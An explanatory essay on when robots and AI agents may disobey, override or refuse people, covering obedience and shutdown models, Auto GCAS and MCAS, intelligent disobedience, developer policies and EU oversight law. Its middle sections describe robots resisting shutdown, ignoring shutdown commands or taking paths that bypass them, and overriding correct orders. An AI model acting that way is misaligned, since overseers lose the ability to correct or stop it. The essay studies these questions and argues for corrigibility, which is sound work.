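A person's decision about whether to use an off switch gives the robot one piece of evidence about what she wants. If she gives it orders every day, the robot gets much more evidence and might eventually know her goals well enough to recognize her mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this possibility in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In each round of their model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a route's duration and toll. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her Boltzmann-rational orders. The rounds are independent, so each action affects only its own round.

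They measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the benefit of disobedience by the autonomy advantage

$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s_n,a_n)-R(s_n,o_n)\bigr]$$

where $o_n$ is the order in round $n$, $a_n$ is what the robot does, $s_n$ is the situation and $R$ is the value to the person. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The main theorem is that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. It can't do worse than obeying because obeying is one of its options. If the person never errs, her order is the best action under every set of weights that fits her past orders, so the robot can't improve on it.

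Suppose Ana always prefers either fast routes or cheap ones, and the car initially considers the two equally likely. Her preferred route is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. She orders her preferred route 80 per cent of the time. The car should obey her first order, which is right with probability 0.8. But if she orders the fast route four times and then the cheap one, the odds are 64 to 1 that she prefers speed, and the car should treat the fifth order as a slip. Obeying every order would give her an average of 8 per trip. In the long run, the car can raise that average to almost 10 by disobeying about one order in five.

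If Ana ordered the route she preferred only 60 per cent of the time, the car could eventually gain 4 per trip instead of 2. But it would take longer to learn her preference, because the same five orders would give odds of only 3.4 to 1. Milli and colleagues found that, in general, a less rational person leaves the robot more to gain, but her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

This reasoning depends on the car's assumption that Ana's preference is fixed and concerns only speed or price. If she ordered the cheap route on the fifth day because she was short of money that week, the car would confidently override a correct order.

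### Goals with something missing

Milli and colleagues tested errors of this kind in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually gained as much as possible from its autonomy. A robot whose model lacked features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

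Suppose, for example, that the bridge takes 20 minutes and costs 2 dollars, the tunnel takes 30 minutes and costs 4, and a toll road takes 40 minutes and costs 6. Ana orders the tunnel because she is afraid of heights and the toll road is too slow. The car's model includes only time and money. The tunnel is exactly halfway between the other two routes on both, so it can't be the single best route, whatever weights the car gives them. A car that acts on its estimate of her goals will therefore disobey her from the first day, however often she repeats the order.

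This is a strong argument against letting an agent override people based on a specified or inferred goal. The more the goal leaves out, the more often sensible orders will look like mistakes to the agent. It will then predict a large gain from overriding exactly when its model of what the person wants is worst.

A wrong estimate of the person's reliability does less damage under some methods of inferring her goals than under others. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make her past orders most probable and ignores any earlier beliefs about her. If a robot using this method thinks Ana is half as reliable as she is, it will infer weights twice as large as it otherwise would, because only the product of reliability and weights affects the predicted orders. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which route comes out best, so the robot behaves as it would have with the right estimate.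 The theoretically best robot lacks this protection because it also uses its earlier beliefs, and its estimate of her reliability determines how much it relies on them relative to her orders.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood also errs towards obedience at the start. If the size of the weights is limited, it always follows the first order, provided some allowed weights would make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks for each whether it would have obeyed had that order been the first. If its model includes all the relevant features, it nearly always would have. If it often would not have, this suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot then stays obedient permanently. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and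 equally well when none were.

Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot could sometimes discard corrections it couldn't explain. Milli and colleagues' robot instead treats its failure to understand as a reason to obey.

### Errors that the robot can't detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) identifies a gap in the test. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose the car's software records the old tunnel and the new tunnel as the same route. Ana always orders the new one. The software predicts "tunnel" every time and passes the test, but then begins driving her through the old one. The test misses the mistake because it compares the software's predictions with its record of her orders, and both treat the two tunnels as one route. If the software confused shutting down with carrying on in the same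 way, it could ignore every later instruction to shut down.

Carey also built a game in which a programming error removes the robot's reason to accept shutdown. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two values are equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky option whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about her wishes. The result is −50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which brings the average down to about −1 even if everything else goes as well as possible.

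Letting the person order a shutdown midway doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a better result from continuing. If the programmers instead build in a shutdown command that the robot can't refuse, the person can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a path on which the shutdown command doesn't work, it takes that path.

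Carey tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down for no reason. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have earned, the robot is nearly indifferent to being shut down, so a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make it do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that their theorem covers only robots whose uncertainty is accurate, and that they had left faulty models for future work. Carey accepts the theorem but doubts that anyone can meet its conditions. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter and have no serious mistakes in its beliefs or goals. An off switch is for when something has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system working correctly. Carey would prefer a small shutdown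 module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no reason to remove.

A robot can also be impossible to correct even when it has no programming errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either two more blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants two at the side, but the robot gives that only a 20 per cent chance. She places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would do the same half the time, so the robot's estimate rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent. It puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started with the block on top, it would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. She can't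 prevent this if the robot initially gives the wrong goal more than a two-thirds chance, however rational it takes her to be.

Their solution is a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate signals. A person who wanted the mixed shape, and knew that the robot was unsure, would put her block on top, because only that shape has a block there. A block at the side must therefore mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a robot reasoning this way learns the goal in one step in games where the person can signal clearly without giving anything up. They tested it only by calculation on the block example. A person who places blocks without thinking about the robot may send signals she doesn't intend. In most teams she could also say what she wanted, but a robot that infers goals only from what people do around it could still have the original problem even if its probabilities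 were correct.

### The case for accepting correction

Soares and colleagues (2015), quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), call an agent corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such an agent cooperates even if it calculates that the correction is a mistake. Carey lists the requirements set by Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too.

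*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups attempts to meet these requirements into making the agent indifferent to shutdown, making it act as though shutdown will never happen, and making it uncertain about its goals, as in the off-switch game. None is a complete solution. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves.

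The main argument for corrigibility is that an agent's decision to defer shouldn't rest on its own estimate of how good it is. Suppose a robot estimates a 99 per cent chance that its action is good, and the person overseeing it misjudges actions 10 per cent of the time. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −100, the robot calculates that acting is worth 8.9 and deferring 8.8, so it acts. But if its true chance of being right is only 70 per cent, acting is worth −23 and deferring 3.3.

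Always waiting therefore lowers the payoff by 0.09 if the robot is as good as it calculates and raises it by 26.3 if the robot is overconfident. Waiting is better if the chance that the robot is overconfident to this degree is more than about one in 300. If a bad action is worth only −10, that threshold rises to nearly one in three. The case for corrigibility is therefore much stronger when an agent's worst mistakes would be catastrophic than when they would be minor.

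Waiting also takes up the person's time. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied how an agent and a human could learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, the agent acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees. The off-switch game is an earlier, single-step version of this model.

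They prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting more autonomously, the human is no worse off. The main condition is that the game has a shared potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as either party's own value when that party changes its behaviour. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the potential rises by the same amount, and so does the part of the human's value that comes from the potential. The rest of her value depends only on the agent's behaviour. They also assume that asking burdens her, which ensures that this part doesn't fall when the agent acts instead.

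In one simulation, an existing agent took an efficient path that crossed lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's task and could only substitute a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the two completed the task without entering the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations.

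The guarantee requires the designer to set rewards that align the agent's interests with the human's. Overman and Bayati treat this as a specification for designers to meet, but an agent with Carey's sign error wouldn't meet it. Nobody can stop an agent that chooses to play in Overman and Bayati's game, because they wanted to study what would lead an agent to defer by choice.

### Why unconditional obedience is also dangerous

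Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly precisely what it should do and her choice contains almost no information about whether the car is doing it. In the earlier ±10 example, if she presses the switch at random, waiting for her is worth 3 and acting is worth 6. A car that obeyed her in fast traffic could kill her. Milli and colleagues similarly think a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

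Even an adult can give a fatal order, such as a confused driver who tells the car to stop on a railway crossing as a train approaches. Obeying will probably kill him, and a car that only objects may run out of time. Even when no one is in danger, a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person who gives the orders, so it loses the whole autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

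A car can refuse to stop on the crossing and still be corrigible. Corrigibility concerns correction and shutdown, and an agent can decline a harmful order without preventing anyone from correcting it later. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* also limits the corrigibility requirement to cases where safe shutdown procedures are ready to use. The car could drive clear of the rails, stop there, and let the driver switch it off or the manufacturer change its software. It could likewise ignore the toddler and obey her parents.

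Each of these exceptions still relies on the car's judgement. The car has to recognize a railway crossing, or tell a child from an adult, and a faulty car could classify every stop as unsafe. But engineers can test in advance how well a car recognizes crossings, and they can limit the exception to the few seconds it takes to get clear. They have no comparable test for whether a car has correctly inferred everything Ana cares about, so it is much harder to justify letting the car override her whenever it calculates that she would be better off.

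## Systems and rules that let machines override or refuse people

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters already use a narrow exception of this kind. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives it back. The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could also counteract its pilots' control inputs. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

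### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers first tried warnings, putting six different systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that alert pilots ignored them or switched them off. Warnings have worked better in aviation as a whole, preventing many such crashes.

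*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how Auto GCAS works. The software locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path, including the recovery the software would fly if it took over, and compares that path with the ground ahead. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, allowing for errors in the map and sensors, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

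To find out how long the software should wait, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rate their anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began at most 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed. Air Force Magazine reports that the system is designed to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

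These figures measure the time left to start a recovery, which is shorter than the time to impact. If an aircraft dives at angle $\gamma$ with speed $v$, and the pull-up has a constant force of $n$ times gravity, the height it loses before it is level is

$$\Delta h=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes 210 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll. The last chance to start it is therefore at 210 metres, when the ground is 1.7 seconds away. The 1.5-second limit corresponds to a height of about 400 metres.

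In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up takes only 24 metres. A system that always acted at 210 metres would take control more than four seconds too early in that dive, and far too late in a 60-degree dive, where the pull-up takes 750 metres. The F-16's designers therefore based the decision on time, although the F-22 team chose a simple preset altitude.

Waiting also gives the software evidence about the pilot. Several seconds earlier, he might have had a good reason to fly low and a plan for pulling up. With half a second left, an alert pilot would already have acted, so inaction suggests that the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, some of whom said that the system never acted before they would have.

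The designers ranked the system's aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid a collision. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source software of this type, explains that under this ranking the software switches itself off if it can't verify its readings of the aircraft's orientation, because a mistaken recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground.

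Pilots can disable Auto GCAS or use a function to overrule a recovery. Before it acts, the system sounds a warning and displays converging arrows. Pilots can also make a recovery steeper by pulling back on the stick. According to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team first let pilots' stick inputs overrule the recovery at any time, but changed this after finding that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum height. A disoriented pilot could easily make such an input, so it is weak evidence that he wants to cancel the recovery.

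Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts depend on judgements about what would have happened without the system. In the first save, the pilot helped with the recovery and pulled 7 g, so he might have recovered without it. The evidence is stronger when the pilot was unconscious, as in two incidents over Nevada that Popular Science reported. Both pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it.

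The US Navy is adopting similar systems. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports successful tests of ATAWS on older F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans to install Auto GCAS on newer ones.

### MCAS and the pilots who fought it

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. This made the nose tend to rise when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft handle as regulators required, and it acted without checking whether a crash was imminent.

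Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and published its final report a year later. A wrongly calibrated sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS used only one at a time. It pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots used the electric switches that adjust the stabiliser, and started again five seconds after they released them. The pilots countered it more than 20 times. Pulling back on the control column would have stopped automatic stabiliser movements on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS.

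The pilots had a way to turn MCAS off. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault and regained control with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew of Flight 610 didn't identify the problem in time.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's accident investigators found that one sensor's reading had jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. This crew did cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In its comments on the Ethiopian report, the US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part but argued that the crew's handling of the stabiliser and engine thrust also contributed.

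| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first approved |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To avoid hitting the ground | To improve handling at a high angle of attack |
| Sensing | Switches off if it can't verify key readings | Relied on one of two sensors |
| Time for the pilot to act | Almost none left | Often minutes |
| Duration | One recovery, then control returns to the pilot | Could act again and again |
| Pilots' knowledge | Briefings, and a warning before it acts | Not in the manuals |
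| Cancelling | Pilot can overrule or disable it | Switches that also disabled the electric controls |

Narrow scope and an agreed harm don't fully explain the difference, because MCAS also had a narrow task, and its pilots were just as keen to avoid losing control of the aircraft. But its scope wasn't narrow in practice, since a faulty sensor could trigger it during an ordinary climb, and nothing limited how many times it could act.

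The sensing was more important. Suppose each of two sensors independently gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that uses one sensor will act wrongly on one flight in 100,000. Software that requires both to agree will switch itself off on about two flights in 100,000, but will act wrongly on at most one in ten billion. Since pilots could fly the 737 MAX safely without MCAS, switching it off too often would have done little harm. Real sensor faults may share a cause, which would make the gain smaller.

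The two systems also acted on opposite evidence about the pilot. Auto GCAS intervenes when a pilot hasn't done what any alert pilot would do. The Lion Air pilots were conscious, had time to respond, and kept correcting the software. Their corrections were strong evidence that its assessment of the situation was wrong, but MCAS only paused after each one. It also didn't use data from the second sensor.

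In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign of MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column. These changes bring MCAS much closer to the conditions under which overriding the pilot has worked on the F-16.

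### Guide dogs and robots that disobey

A machine needs less authority to refuse an order than to override one. The usual model for refusal is the guide dog, which trainers teach to disobey unsafe commands. If its blind handler says "go" as a car approaches, the dog stays where it is. Roboticists call this intelligent disobedience.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies Mirsky and Stone's five-step version of intelligent disobedience to a service robot. The robot starts with global objectives that always hold, such as keeping people safe. It then works out the person's local objective, which is what they want now, and how they plan to achieve it. Next it checks whether the order conflicts with the global objectives. If it does, the robot looks for a way to resolve the conflict, which could range from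 suggesting another method to ignoring the order.

In their example, a care-home resident called Mohammed has breathing problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching a bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

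That conclusion depends on which options the robot's designers thought of. They listed only three ways for Mohammed to relax (gum, meditation and smoking), so his insistence on the bag seems to point to smoking. Paster and colleagues concede that the bag may contain a phone he wants to use. In that case, the robot could have taken his insistence as a sign that its list was incomplete. It could have quickly asked him what he wanted from the bag, and nothing irreversible would have happened in the meantime.

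Mohammed also differs from the guide dog's handler because he may know exactly what smoking does to him and prefer to smoke anyway. The dog's disobedience serves the handler's own goal of not being hit by a car, and the dog has information that she lacks. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health. They also let designers decide when disobedience is justified, and give no method for handling people whose objectives conflict. They propose tests in simulations and games but report no results.

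### A chain of command for refusals

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should be able to refuse an order only if it can justify the refusal. Because the machine may be wrong, they also want a chain of command that lets the user overrule some of its objections. In their scheme, a machine first checks whether it can carry out an order, then whether doing so would be unsafe, break a legal or ethical norm, or disrupt more important work. It may skip these checks for routine orders to save time.

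Which refusals the user can overrule depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A car is running a red light as the user orders a robot guide dog to cross | Yes |
| Danger to others | An order would put workers near an industrial robot at risk | No |
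| Danger to the machine | Driving off-road would damage a robot taxi | In an emergency |
| A legal, ethical or social norm | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot is already due to clean the floor | In an emergency |

The machine would give its reasons for refusing through one channel, including a safety analysis if the reason was danger. The user would use a second channel to show that she was authorised to overrule the machine and accept liability for the result. If the objection was legal or ethical, they would have to discuss it first. After the user replied, the machine would reconsider the order and could still refuse it.

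Slavkovik and colleagues say the user in the guide-dog example should have no power to force the crossing, which conflicts with their general rule that users can overrule refusals made for their own safety. The rule makes sense for a person who knows the risk and accepts it, but a blind handler who doesn't know about the car hasn't accepted that risk. A machine could tell her about the car and let her overrule its refusal only if she has time to understand the warning, which she may not have at a crossing.

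A second problem is that Slavkovik and colleagues protect other people inconsistently. They don't let a user overrule a refusal made to protect bystanders, partly because bystanders can't consent to the danger. But under their rule for unethical orders, a user who accepts liability could force an assistant to send phishing emails, which is one of their own examples. The recipients haven't consented either. The user might have to compensate them later, but only if somebody can find him and he can pay. It would be more consistent to let users overrule an ethical refusal only when the harm falls mainly on themselves.

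Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to build such machines. Designers could list the orders to refuse, set conditions that trigger the checks, or have the machine check orders at random and learn which kinds need checking. Some conditions could come from experience. For example, after too many accidents, a car could refuse to let people take over at night. That rule would need the kind of comparison discussed earlier, because night driving may be just as dangerous when the software is driving. This is a position paper and reports no experimental tests of these designs.

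### What developers tell AI agents to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their language models to handle such conflicts. Both distinguish between users and the businesses that build products on the models, which Anthropic calls operators and OpenAI calls developers.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets Claude disagree with anyone it works for, including Anthropic. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not resist by lying, sabotaging the work, secretly doing it badly or trying to avoid shutdown or retraining. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, at least for now. The constitution recommends special caution before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is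 most likely to be worth the delay.

An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services if someone's life is at risk.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's. If a user's request seems mistaken or at odds with her goals, the model should point this out but leave the final decision to her. If it won't do something, it should say so and not quietly do a worse job. It shouldn't take on goals of its own, such as enforcing the law through whistleblowing or vigilantism. When it works as an agent, it should stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects.

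Both documents therefore allow a model to object and decline, but almost never to override people. A model that thinks a user's payment is a mistake may warn her or refuse to send it, but it shouldn't send the money somewhere else. The model may have misunderstood her purpose, and it can usually wait for an answer, so the conditions that justify Auto GCAS rarely hold.

The companies' chains of command differ from the one that Slavkovik and colleagues propose. A user can't override the most serious refusals by accepting liability, because the rules behind them outrank her instructions. This protects third parties better, but it gives her no remedy within the conversation when the model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one. The documents describe how the companies intend models to behave, and models don't always comply. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested, for example, often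 made damaging changes despite having evidence against doing so.

### The human-oversight duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and notice when they are relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

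Article 14 doesn't say when a system may refuse an order. It probably allows many refusals, but a system that changed a person's decision and kept her from reversing the change would be hard to reconcile with it. The article also requires a safe state when a system is interrupted, so a car that cleared a railway crossing before stopping would fit it better than one that stopped on the rails. However, the article doesn't directly govern cars or civil aircraft, because they have their own EU safety laws, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

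These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

### How people react

The pilots studied by Koltai and colleagues valued a system that avoided unnecessary takeovers. In a related survey, pilots and engineers chose the highest level of automation they would accept for the Auto GCAS manoeuvre. Among the pilots, 65 per cent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues found that 80 per cent of 15 engineers chose the same level.

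Operational pilots seem to have accepted it too. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that pilots resisted it at first but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that F-16 pilots interviewed during the first year of the study generally received the system well.

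This evidence has limits. Skoog also co-wrote the two studies of test pilots and engineers, whose participants had worked on the system. None of the studies compared pilots who had experienced an override with similar pilots who hadn't. More importantly, Auto GCAS almost never acts against a decision that an alert pilot would defend, so its popularity is weak evidence of how people would respond if software regularly overrode choices they still believed were right. Tennis officials were in that position when Hawk-Eye overturned their calls, and they changed how they made close calls.

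Refusals can also change what people do. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz had a humanoid robot protest and show distress when people ordered it to do a task. The protests made people less likely to finish the task and less comfortable about giving the order. But a display of distress is not evidence that an order is wrong, so a robot that used it to stop people could be just as persuasive when it was mistaken.

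In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) varied the agent's autonomy and explanations in simulated teams facing morally sensitive situations. The results suggest that people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision.

This gives some support to the requirement by Slavkovik and colleagues that a machine explain its refusal before a user accepts liability for overruling it, because a person who knows the likely consequences has a better basis for accepting them. But a user can feel responsible without having had a fair chance to decide. If she gets three seconds to read a safety analysis, she may accept liability for a risk she hasn't understood.
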